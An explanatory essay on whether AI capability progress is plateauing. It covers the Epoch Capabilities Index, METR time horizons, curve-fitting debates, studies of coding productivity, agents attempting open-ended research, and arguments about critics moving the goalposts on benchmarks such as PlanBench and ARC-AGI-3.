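Models eventually approach the maximum score on any single test, public or custom, and the scores may reflect what one developer trained for. Epoch AI and METR try to avoid these problems with scales that don't stop at 100%. Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks into one index, and METR measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete.

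### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) borrows its method from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks. The statistical model, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out, gives each AI model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is then

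score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shape, so a model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Here is an invented example with two benchmarks, both with a slope of 0.15:

| Model's capability | Score on easy benchmark (difficulty 120) | Score on hard benchmark (difficulty 155) |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 82% | 2% |
| 150 | 98.9% | 32% |
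| 165 | 99.9% | 82% |

The two stronger models are one point apart on the easy benchmark, which is saturated, and 50 points apart on the hard one. The index can therefore keep rising after scores on the easy benchmark level off. Results from models tested on both benchmarks show how much harder the second one is, so a new model doesn't need to be tested on every benchmark. But the method needs a supply of hard benchmarks, because the index could no longer separate the best models if they saturated all 41.

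*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* explains that Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023 and o1 scored 142.3 in December 2024. GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, 17 points above GPT-5, which came out 13 months earlier.

### Still rising, but not still accelerating

Epoch AI estimates that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 8. Epoch's September 2026 update gives 14 points a year since September 2024, and the step from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra works out to about 16. So progress sped up once and has been steady since. This contradicts the claims that scores are flat or that progress is slowing, but it also doesn't support the expectation that each year's gain will be larger than the last.

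In early 2026 there was some reason to suspect a second speed-up. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* asked whether Claude Mythos Preview had broken away from the post-2024 trend. At that time, only outsiders had estimated the model's ECI. The later result for GPT-6 Astra suggests that no lasting break occurred, since a rise of 15 points a year from GPT-5 would have led to about 166. A gradual acceleration could be harder to spot because, as Epoch AI notes, the test for accelerations in its paper assumes that the pace changes on a single date.

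Whether the rise is "steady" also depends on the scale. *General capability* compares the ECI to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. If each ECI point above 150 represented half as much ability as each point below, the same straight line would describe a slowdown. Rescaling the points this way can't turn a rise into a flat line, because it doesn't change the order of the models. The evidence that scores are still rising is therefore stronger than the evidence about how fast.

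A single number can also hide a plateau in one skill, such as refusing requests that lack necessary information. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces the single scale with estimates of four separate abilities, partly because some tests are trivial for people but hard for models.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR first establishes how long each task takes people who are skilled at that kind of work. Its original suite had 170 tasks, from small software jobs to machine-learning research problems meant to take an expert about eight hours. It then runs a model on the tasks and fits the curve

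p = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, β is the steepness of the curve, and h is the time horizon. At t = h the chance is 50%. With β = 1 the formula simplifies to p = h / (h + t), so a model with a two-hour horizon would complete 80% of half-hour tasks, half of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

METR chose the curve for convenience and did not derive it from a theory of why models fail. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied the method to a collection of mathematical programming problems and compared it with a curve on which success falls exponentially with the time a human needs. Both curves gave much the same ranking of models and horizons of the same order of magnitude, which supports the ranking more than the exact hours.

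The choice of tasks also matters. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and fixed or removed tasks with confusing descriptions or faulty scoring. GPT-5's horizon rose from two hours and 17 minutes to three hours and 34 minutes, and GPT-4's fell from about five minutes to three and a half. The doubling time between these two models therefore shortened from 6.1 months to 4.9, although neither model had changed. In March 2026, METR corrected a modelling problem, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

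The first four horizons below come from METR's table of January 2026, before that correction.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |

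Estimates of the doubling time differ mainly because they cover different periods. *METR time horizons now 10x year* puts recent growth at tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It forecasts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning will already take up a sizable share of computing budgets. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a doubling time of roughly four months.

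| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| METR, since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| METR, since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| METR, since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| *METR time horizons now 10x year* | 110 days | 10-fold |
| Anthropic | about 4 months | 8-fold |

All the recent estimates are faster than the long-run one, so none of them supports a slowdown up to early 2026.

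### Why the series stops at 16 hours

METR says measurements of horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Suppose each of the 31 longest tasks took a person 12 hours. By the simplified formula, a model with a 16-hour horizon would complete 57% of them, and a model with a 32-hour horizon 73%. With 31 tasks, that 16-point difference has a standard error of 12 points, so METR could easily miss a doubling of the horizon. Shorter tasks help even less, because both models would solve nearly all of them. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the expanded suite as nearly saturated.

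METR says its June figures for GPT-5.6 Sol are not robust either. At the start of September, its tracker had no horizon for Claude Opus 5, which came out in July. METR explains on the tracker that it may measure some models late or skip them because of limited capacity, so the lack of newer figures is not evidence of a plateau or of continued growth. Clark (2026) reports in *Automating AI Research* that Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, thought models might plausibly handle tasks of about 100 hours by the end of 2026. METR could not confirm or refute that with its current suite.

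### An exponential or the start of an S-curve

A horizon that doubles at regular intervals grows exponentially. Critics reply that the early part of an S-curve looks the same, and the mathematics supports them. If an S-curve has a ceiling γ, its height h at time x (in suitable units) satisfies

h = γeˣ(1 − h/γ)

The first part, γeˣ, is an exponential. The S-curve falls below it by a fraction equal to the share of the ceiling already reached. When the horizon is at a tenth of its ceiling, the shortfall is only 10%, smaller than METR's own correction to some recent models. So the data can't rule out a ceiling at ten times the present level, though they can rule out one that models have already passed.

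METR had found that an S-curve fitted to its data would not begin to level off until far in the future. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that the ceiling is much closer. They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models up to November 2025 and placed the inflection point, where growth begins to slow, on 6 June 2025. Their curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

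That comparison favors the S-curve, as the researchers acknowledge. They minimized errors in minutes, whereas METR minimized errors in the logarithm of the horizon. In minutes, predicting ten for GPT-4 instead of five adds 25 to the squared error, while missing GPT-5's 137 minutes by a tenth adds 188. The fit therefore depends mostly on the 2025 models and very little on the six years of growth before them. The S-curve also has an extra parameter, and nobody had tested either curve on data that hadn't been used to fit it.

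This particular S-curve was wrong almost as soon as it appeared. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, so the fitted curve must have been above half its ceiling by GPT-5's release in August 2025. The curve typically misses the horizons by about five minutes, so its value on that date must be close to GPT-5's horizon of two hours and 17 minutes, and its ceiling can't be much more than five hours. Adjusting for the new task suite, which raised GPT-5's horizon by more than half, gives a ceiling of about eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in the same month as the paper, had a horizon of about 12 hours.

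Ge and colleagues' second model is harder to dismiss. It multiplies two S-curves, one for the base model's abilities and one for reasoning, with inflection points in November 2024 and June 2026. They also prove that a product of such curves, if their inflection points are evenly spaced, can look exponential until the last curve levels off. If the model is right, growth lasts only as long as new methods keep arriving, and reasoning models did arrive just as ordinary ones had stalled on PlanBench. The model's forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026 and then flattens. By then the longest time horizons were already beyond what METR can measure, so its data can't show which forecast is right. The ECI's steady rise through September is slight evidence against an early plateau, but three months after an inflection point is too soon to expect much flattening. Ge and colleagues themselves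 call continued exponential growth plausible and say they aimed to show how fragile such forecasts are.

### OpenAI's research tasks

Neither the ECI nor the time horizon measures what happens when people use models at work. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), Ramez Naam, who is outside OpenAI, interprets the company's measurements on real research tasks as roughly flat from January to July 2026.

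If he is right, the plateau would matter, because OpenAI's scores on public tests such as BrowseComp were rising over the same months. But seven months is a short period, and it ends before the release of GPT-6 Astra. The meaning of a flat success rate also depends on how the tasks were chosen. On a fixed set with plenty of room for improvement, it would suggest that the newer models were no better at this work. But if the tasks are whatever researchers choose to delegate, they may hand over harder ones as models improve, and the success rate could stay level while ability rises.

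### More code, but not as much more software

Much larger data exist for programming, where *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for storing and sharing code. The study compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because current non-adopters might be using AI privately. The table shows the average increase 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, for tools that complete code as the developer types and for agents that work alongside them.

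| Output | Autocomplete | Agents alongside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

Together, all three kinds of tool, including agents that work on their own, increased commits by 180%, projects by 50% and releases by 30%. These figures are averages of each developer's percentage change, so someone who went from one commit a week to two counts as much as someone who went from 50 to 100. Agents that work alongside the developer increased commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active quarter.

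Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking effect by the human work needed at each stage, such as reviewing and testing. If AI multiplies the output of one stage by A and people do no more work at the next, the next stage's output grows by the factor

G = [θAʳ + (1 − θ)]^(1/r)

Their best fit to the autocomplete data has θ = 0.75 and r = −3. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28, which gives G = 1.54 for files, close to the observed 1.51. Even with unlimited code, G could not exceed 1.59. Models could therefore be improving rapidly while releases rise only modestly, so the 30% is not a good measure of the models' ability. It is better evidence for one version of the usefulness claim, that much of the gain never reaches the people who use the software.

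The same study has evidence against the stronger claim that newer models don't help developers more than older ones. Among early adopters of Anthropic's Claude Code, the tool's effect on their commits fell and then levelled off under Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, but rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. These were the same people using the same tool, so the better model is the most likely cause.

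Developers chose when to adopt, perhaps at the start of a busy period. To see how much this could matter, the researchers applied their method to two tools without AI. GitHub Pro had no lasting effect on commits, and Docker, which may really help developers, had an effect of 23%, so busy periods alone are unlikely to explain an effect of 109%. The study covers only public code and people who adopted by December 2025, and it does not directly measure quality. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) cites earlier work that found short-term gains in speed in projects that adopted the AI editor Cursor, but also more technical debt, meaning code that will take extra work to maintain.

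App stores show a similar gap. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet each month's new apps together still received about the same number of ratings in their first three months, and the share with fewer than ten ratings grew from 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps are poor or users don't find them.

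### Two research projects, graded by people who had done them

Anthropic reports that AI systems reproduced about 20% of the published results in CORE-Bench in 2024 and saturated the test fifteen months later. CORE-Bench gives the system a finished study's code and data. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents only the research question. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when data in a table have drifted from what a model expects. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each, with $3,000 of model use and rented processors. An author of each original paper then graded the result as a conference reviewer would.

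Both papers failed, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashing machines, although nine of the 11 colleagues who had answered a question about this in advance expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The papers failed mostly because of poor judgement. The agent on the personas project planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals, found nothing, and concluded that no useful signal existed. Other AI systems reviewed the work and pointed out many of the faults that human experts later raised, but the agents added caveats instead of changing their approach. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

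A rerun of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own harness failed in much the same way, so the first harness probably doesn't fully explain the original failure. The graders had answered the same questions themselves and knew that an AI had written the papers, which may have made them stricter. A more lenient reviewer would probably still have rejected both papers, since each also exceeded the conference's page limit.

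Two projects are enough to show that success on research tasks with a fixed score doesn't guarantee success on open questions, but they can't show that progress has plateaued, because no older model attempted the same work. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.

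## What critics said would count, and the charge of moving the goalposts

Open-ended research is a much harder test than stacking blocks. People who think AI is progressing quickly often complain that critics turn to such tests only after models have passed the easier ones, which they call moving the goalposts. Strictly speaking, a critic moves the goalposts by replacing a stated test with a harder one after a model has passed it, without a reason that held before the model passed. The charge matters for the plateau claim because someone who keeps changing tests can always point to one with low scores.

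### The AI effect and the case for changing a test

The charge of moving the goalposts is older than language models. People tend to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it, a habit known as the "AI effect". The historian Pamela McCorduck described it in her 2004 book *Machines Who Think*, and an old joke defines AI as whatever hasn't been done yet. Chess is the usual example. After IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, critics said it had won by brute force.

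A test usually stands in for an ability that is hard to measure directly. Many people expected a machine that played chess well to be intelligent in other ways too. Deep Blue could only play chess, so chess turned out to be a poor test of general intelligence. Critics could reasonably stop treating it as one, as long as they didn't deny that machines could now play chess well.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) applies this defence to language models. He accepts that the charge is often fair, but says that if someone had shown him Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of all knowledge work. Models have since acquired the general understanding and reasoning that he thought would be enough for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as, for example, completely automating 95% of knowledge-work jobs. They still can't do that,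 so he concludes that his earlier idea of what AGI requires was too narrow.

Patel's evidence is that the models bring in little revenue. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and he thinks companies would pay trillions for models that could replace them. He rejects the explanation that businesses take a long time to adopt any new technology, because a model as capable as a person should be easier to take on than a new employee. If he underestimates the delay, low revenue is weaker evidence about the models' abilities than he thinks.

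Patel also predicts that he will move his goalposts again. He expects that by 2030 models will have made significant progress in learning on the job and will earn hundreds of billions of dollars, and that he will then say they still lack other abilities. He can't name those abilities yet, so he could use this argument to justify any number of shifts. It remains testable only because his final measures, jobs and revenue, stay fixed. The argument also doesn't support the claim that scores are flat, since he says that models are becoming more impressive as fast as the optimists predicted.

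It is therefore important to check which claim a critic has made. *A Bear Case*, for example, predicts continued progress but doubts that any known method will lead to AGI. Rising scores don't refute that. In each case, four questions help to separate a fair change of test from an unfair one:

1. Did the critic state the bar before a model reached it?
2. Did the model meet the bar on its own terms?
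3. Does the new bar fix a fault that someone has shown in the old one?
4. Has the critic said what result would settle the matter next?

Optimists should have to answer them too, since they can lower a bar as easily as critics can raise one.

### PlanBench after o1

In September 2024, Valmeekam and colleagues called their benchmark a "useful marker of LLM progress (or lack thereof)" on planning and reasoning. In the same paper, they reported o1-preview's near-perfect score on ordinary Blocksworld and argued that tests of reasoning models must also consider efficiency, cost and guarantees of correctness.

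An unfriendly reader could say that the critics treated accuracy as the test while models failed, then asked for more once one succeeded. They also classed o1 as a new kind of model, which let the paper's title still say that language models can't plan. They didn't say what price or speed would satisfy them. Their demand for a guarantee is even more of a problem, because no benchmark score, however high, can meet it.

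More evidence supports the friendlier reading. o1-preview had passed only the easiest part of the test and still failed almost half of the Mystery problems. The group had always meant PlanBench to be an extensible set of tools, and they warned that a fixed set of problems gives only an upper limit on ability. They also had reason to start measuring cost, since o1-preview was far more expensive than GPT-4. An ordinary model's running time depends only on how much it writes, whereas a reasoning model uses more computation on some problems than on others.

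The group's interest in guarantees also predated o1. It had already paired ordinary models with programs that check their plans, and had solved 82% of a subset of the Blocksworld problems that way. The separate label for o1 followed OpenAI's own decision to restart its numbering at 1 to mark a new series. The label is fair in an argument about ordinary language models but would be misleading in one about whether AI can plan.

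Valmeekam and colleagues therefore do well on the first three questions and badly on the fourth. Corrêa and colleagues later wrote that whether language models can plan "is settling", and that it is now more useful to ask what to build with models that can. They agree with Valmeekam and colleagues about cost, which they call decisive for practical use, and add that classical planners still have a clear advantage at finding the shortest plan. But they acknowledge that models have passed the old test before they list what remains.

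Their results nearly meet the standard that PlanBench's designers set in 2022, that a model capable of real reasoning should still solve a problem after its names are changed. Renaming reduced the number of solved tasks from 104 to 97 in the four domains that Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised despite the random names, and from 141 to 134 in the four it never recognised. If the model had depended on recognising familiar puzzles, it should have lost many more tasks in the second group. "Settling" fairly describes the ability to find valid plans, although about a third of the tasks remain unsolved.

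### Shallow and deep thinking

A critic can also avoid moving the goalposts by choosing a standard that nobody knows how to measure. In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, Lunt (2025) divides human thinking into shallow thinking, which includes recall, arithmetic and step-by-step logic, and deep thinking, which makes new and useful connections, such as those behind a clever joke or a scientific breakthrough. Lunt thinks the design of language models has limited their improvement to shallow thinking. GPT-3, for example, passes information through 96 layers in one direction to produce each token, so it can't go back to try another path. Having a model write out its reasoning helps, but Lunt considers this a makeshift solution.

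A footnote adds that language models are already plateauing, and that better reasoning and agents have hidden the plateau. Benchmarks can hardly test that version of the claim because it excludes the changes behind many of the recent gains.

In the discussion, a reader objected that critics always find something models can't yet do and call it different in kind. The reader added that many earlier arguments about the limits of the design had failed, so a new one should explain why it is different. Lunt denied moving the goalposts, saying that models had always been bad at deep thinking and still were. That answers the charge, but Lunt also admitted having no way to measure deep thinking except personal judgement, and argued that nobody could call the hypothesis wrong until someone had built a test, which leaves optimists with no existing result they can cite against it.

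Lunt's *Shallow vs deep thinking* first suggested testing language models on randomly generated games, but dismissed the experiment as pointless because the models would obviously fail. A reader then proposed a simpler test in which several models and some people would play three newly invented board games, with the tournament repeated every year. The reader said beforehand that there would be reason to expect slower progress if all the models were about equally bad, or if GPT-4 was nearly as good as GPT-5.

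Lunt's *LLMs Suck at Deep Thinking Part 3* describes a similar experiment with three classic games and three new ones modelled on them. Four OpenAI models, a program that moved at random, and a team of five people played each other once at every game, for a total of 90 matches. A win earned one point and a draw half a point, so a player could earn at most ten points in each row of this table.

| Games | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 | Humans |
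|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple: Connect 4 and a new variant | 3 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Medium: Go on a small board and a new variant | 0 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| Complex: chess and a new variant | 2.5 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 9.5 |

Lunt predicted that models would do worse against humans at complex games than at simple ones, and they did. The human players beat GPT-5 at both complex games and lost to it at both simple ones. This is only weak evidence, because the same pattern would come up one time in 16 if each of the four games were a coin toss. Lunt also predicted that newer models would improve less at complex games. From GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, the gain was 5.5 points at complex games and 7 at simple ones, a difference that a few lucky wins could explain. Lunt reports that a third prediction, that models would do worse at the new games than at the classic ones, failed.

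The experiment favors the optimists by the standard the reader had proposed. On the three new games, GPT-5 scored 14 points out of 15, the humans scored 9.5 and GPT-4o scored 5. The humans were beginners whom Lunt knew, so the comparison between models is more informative than the one with people.

When another reader pointed out that models were clearly improving at complex games, Lunt replied that those games need shallow thinking too. After that reply, a higher chess score no longer counts against the hypothesis. Only the gap between scores on complex and simple games could count against it, and measuring that gap would take far more than 90 games.

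Lunt's dated predictions run to the end of 2027, so it is too early to score them. Some are fairly clear, such as the prediction that people will by then broadly acknowledge that language models are plateauing. Others would be hard to prove wrong. One says that AI won't produce important scientific breakthroughs "except by accident", and a critic could call almost any discovery an accident.

### Three versions of ARC-AGI

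ARC-AGI looks like a case of moving goalposts, since its makers have twice replaced it with a harder version. The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the first version in 2019, with colored-grid puzzles in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few examples. The second version, from March 2025, has harder puzzles of the same type. The third, from March 2026, consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal.

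When the second version of Chollet's benchmark appeared, some people accused him of having claimed more for the first version before models had mostly solved it. His defenders replied that he had always described its tasks as easy, even for children, and had never treated a high score as proof of AGI. The first version was also flawed because, by Chollet's account, a program could solve about half of its tasks by brute-force search, without the kind of reasoning he wanted to test.

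The third version is easier to judge because its makers stated their terms at the start. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation that runs the tests said at launch that a top score would not prove a system was AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. When GPT-6 Astra reached a top score in September 2026, the foundation called the result a major milestone but, in keeping with that statement, did not call the model AGI.

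ARC Prize also reports that one of its predictions failed. It had expected models to need many more actions than people, even in games they solved. It therefore set a human baseline by having about 500 members of the public play the games and taking the median number of actions among those who finished each level. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation concluded that the model had surpassed people on its measure of efficiency.

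ARC Prize is considering testing open-ended innovation and the ability of AI systems to improve themselves next, because its current games have fixed rules and goals, unlike most of real life. That was equally true before any model did well at the games. But ARC Prize has not yet said what would count as a pass on the new tests.

Replacing a solved test makes it easier to detect a plateau. Gemini 3.1 Pro has scored 98% on the first version, so flat scores there would now be weak evidence of a plateau. On the third version, the best score under comparable conditions rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September.

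### Two scores for the same model

GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with a different harness. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long sessions, using features that OpenAI designed. The table shows the score at each level of reasoning effort.

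| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI said in its launch announcement that the model saturates the test, which is true with the company's own features, where it scored 99.9%. The previous best score was Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, from July, but part of the difference comes from the harness. On the shared harness, the new model gains about 33 points over Claude Opus 5. Changing only the harness adds another 36 points at maximum effort.

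The higher score is still legitimate, because developers who build on the model can use the same features. A larger budget doesn't explain it, since the run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the best run on the Standard harness. ARC Prize uses the two harnesses to answer different questions and plans to publish both scores for future models. Measuring progress with the Provider Adapter would require running the older models with their own developers' features as well.

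Optimists do the equivalent of moving the goalposts when a model passes a stated test under easier conditions and they report the result as progress in the model. An example would be comparing a group of ten agents on BrowseComp with an earlier single agent. Both optimists and critics can avoid the problem by stating, before a model is released, which harness, budget and number of agents will count.

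### Reliability and public bets

Gary Marcus has probably faced the charge more often than any other critic. He often objects that models are unreliable, because one may do something impressive once and fail at it the next time, and the tests he has proposed reflect this. Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* lists two: reading a novel and reliably answering questions about it, and converting arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. In January 2025, forecasters on the site gave AI a 99% chance of doing the first before 2030 and a 90% chance of doing the second.

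Concerns about reliability predate the models' successes. In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then at OpenAI, said that if language models turned out to be economically disappointing, the reason would be reliability. Errors compound over long tasks, which supports his view.

But "reliably" can't be tested without a maximum error rate. A model that is right 99.9% of the time still makes a thousand mistakes in a million answers, so critics will always be able to find examples to post. A testable criterion might require an error rate below 1%. If a model answered 300 randomly chosen questions about new novels without a mistake, one could be 95% confident that it had met that standard.

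Both sides of a bet must agree on what would count. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) offered Musk a bet in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, after he wrote about AGI on Twitter. Two years later, Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. Marcus again offered to bet against him, and *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI* reports that an investor raised the stake to ten million dollars. In *Superhuman AGI is not nigh*, Marcus admitted that models might manage some items on his lists by the deadline, but not all, and noted that Musk hadn't taken the bet. The deadline has passed, and by most definitions Musk's forecast was wrong.

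Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, did accept a bet with Marcus. They agreed in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* on ten tasks taken from Marcus's earlier essays and on a panel of judges. If AI can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses.

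At those odds, Brundage needs a 91% chance of winning to break even. In January 2025, the 54 forecasters on Metaculus gave him a 17% chance. One reason may be that three of the tasks require work worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, an Oscar or a Nobel Prize. As a reader commented under Marcus and Brundage's post, that is more than most people would expect of AGI. If AI failed at those three tasks, Brundage would lose even if it did the other seven perfectly. The bet scores well on all four questions as a test of whether AI will soon match leading experts, but it doesn't test whether progress has plateaued, because Marcus could win after three years of rapid progress.

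Benchmark scores played a larger part in a bet that the researchers Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered to people who expected AGI soon. The tasks in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* include scoring over 80% on every subject in the knowledge test MMLU, and building a robot that washes dishes and puts them away without breaking any. According to Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, the two would win only if no more than one of the tasks was completed by the end of 2025.

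The offer shows why the exact terms matter. GPT-4's 86% on MMLU was an average, so it didn't prove that the model had passed 80% in every subject. A gold medal in a mathematics competition counted only if the problems had clearly not been in the training data, and one of the other mathematics tests allowed no calculator. Without these conditions, the two sides could have disagreed about whether a model had passed.

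### Forecasts that came true early, late or not at all

Optimists' most clearly successful forecasts were about measured performance. Khoja gave a 90% chance in *AI and Its Consequences* that by the end of March 2027 AI agents would complete half of software tasks that take people eight hours or more. By METR's estimate, Claude Opus 4.6 passed that level in February 2026, more than a year before the deadline.

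Experts' benchmark forecasts have often been too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and forecasters with strong records, reported in 2026 that recent results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Planned Obsolescence, whose author is not a sceptic, also underestimated progress in software engineering.

Forecasts about wider effects have done worse. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems surpass the best human programmers in March 2027. The group later estimated that AI's contribution to the speed of research was only 17% of what they had predicted it would be by then. Benchmark scores and data center construction were much closer to the forecast.

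Kokotajlo has since moved his central estimate from 2027 to 2028. Changing a forecast is not a fault if the old one stays on the record. But the title suggested a more definite date than the group intended. In a reply to Lunt, the co-author Eli Lifland wrote that the scenario had been at about his 80th percentile for speed, so he thought slower progress much more likely. Readers who judge the forecast by its title will probably count it as a failure, while Lifland can fairly say that he never expected progress to be that fast. When pressed for a date for the same milestone, Lunt named 2050 and called the guess almost worthless.

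Kokotajlo's earlier record is better. Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* reviews the year-by-year forecast up to 2026 that he wrote in 2021. He foresaw the conflict between the United States and China over computer chips but placed it in 2024, two years too late. He predicted that by 2025 developers would have lost interest in making models bigger and would instead let them run longer before answering, in organised groups he called bureaucracies. This fairly describes reasoning models and teams of agents, and he anticipated both the pretraining claim and the reason scores kept rising anyway.

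These cases are too few, and too easy to cherry-pick, to show which side forecasts better. But they fit Patel's remark that models become more impressive at the pace optimists predict and more useful at the pace sceptics predict. If he is right, each side can cite a forecast that came true because they were forecasting different things.

In 2025, Patel and Lunt both named learning from experience as a missing ability. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) introduced a benchmark for it in July, which no model has yet clearly passed. Models play the complex board game *Earthborne Rangers* repeatedly to test whether their results improve with practice. Epoch AI had seen little evidence of improvement by then, two months before the release of GPT-6 Astra. Critics who consider this ability decisive can now say in advance how much improvement would change their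 minds.
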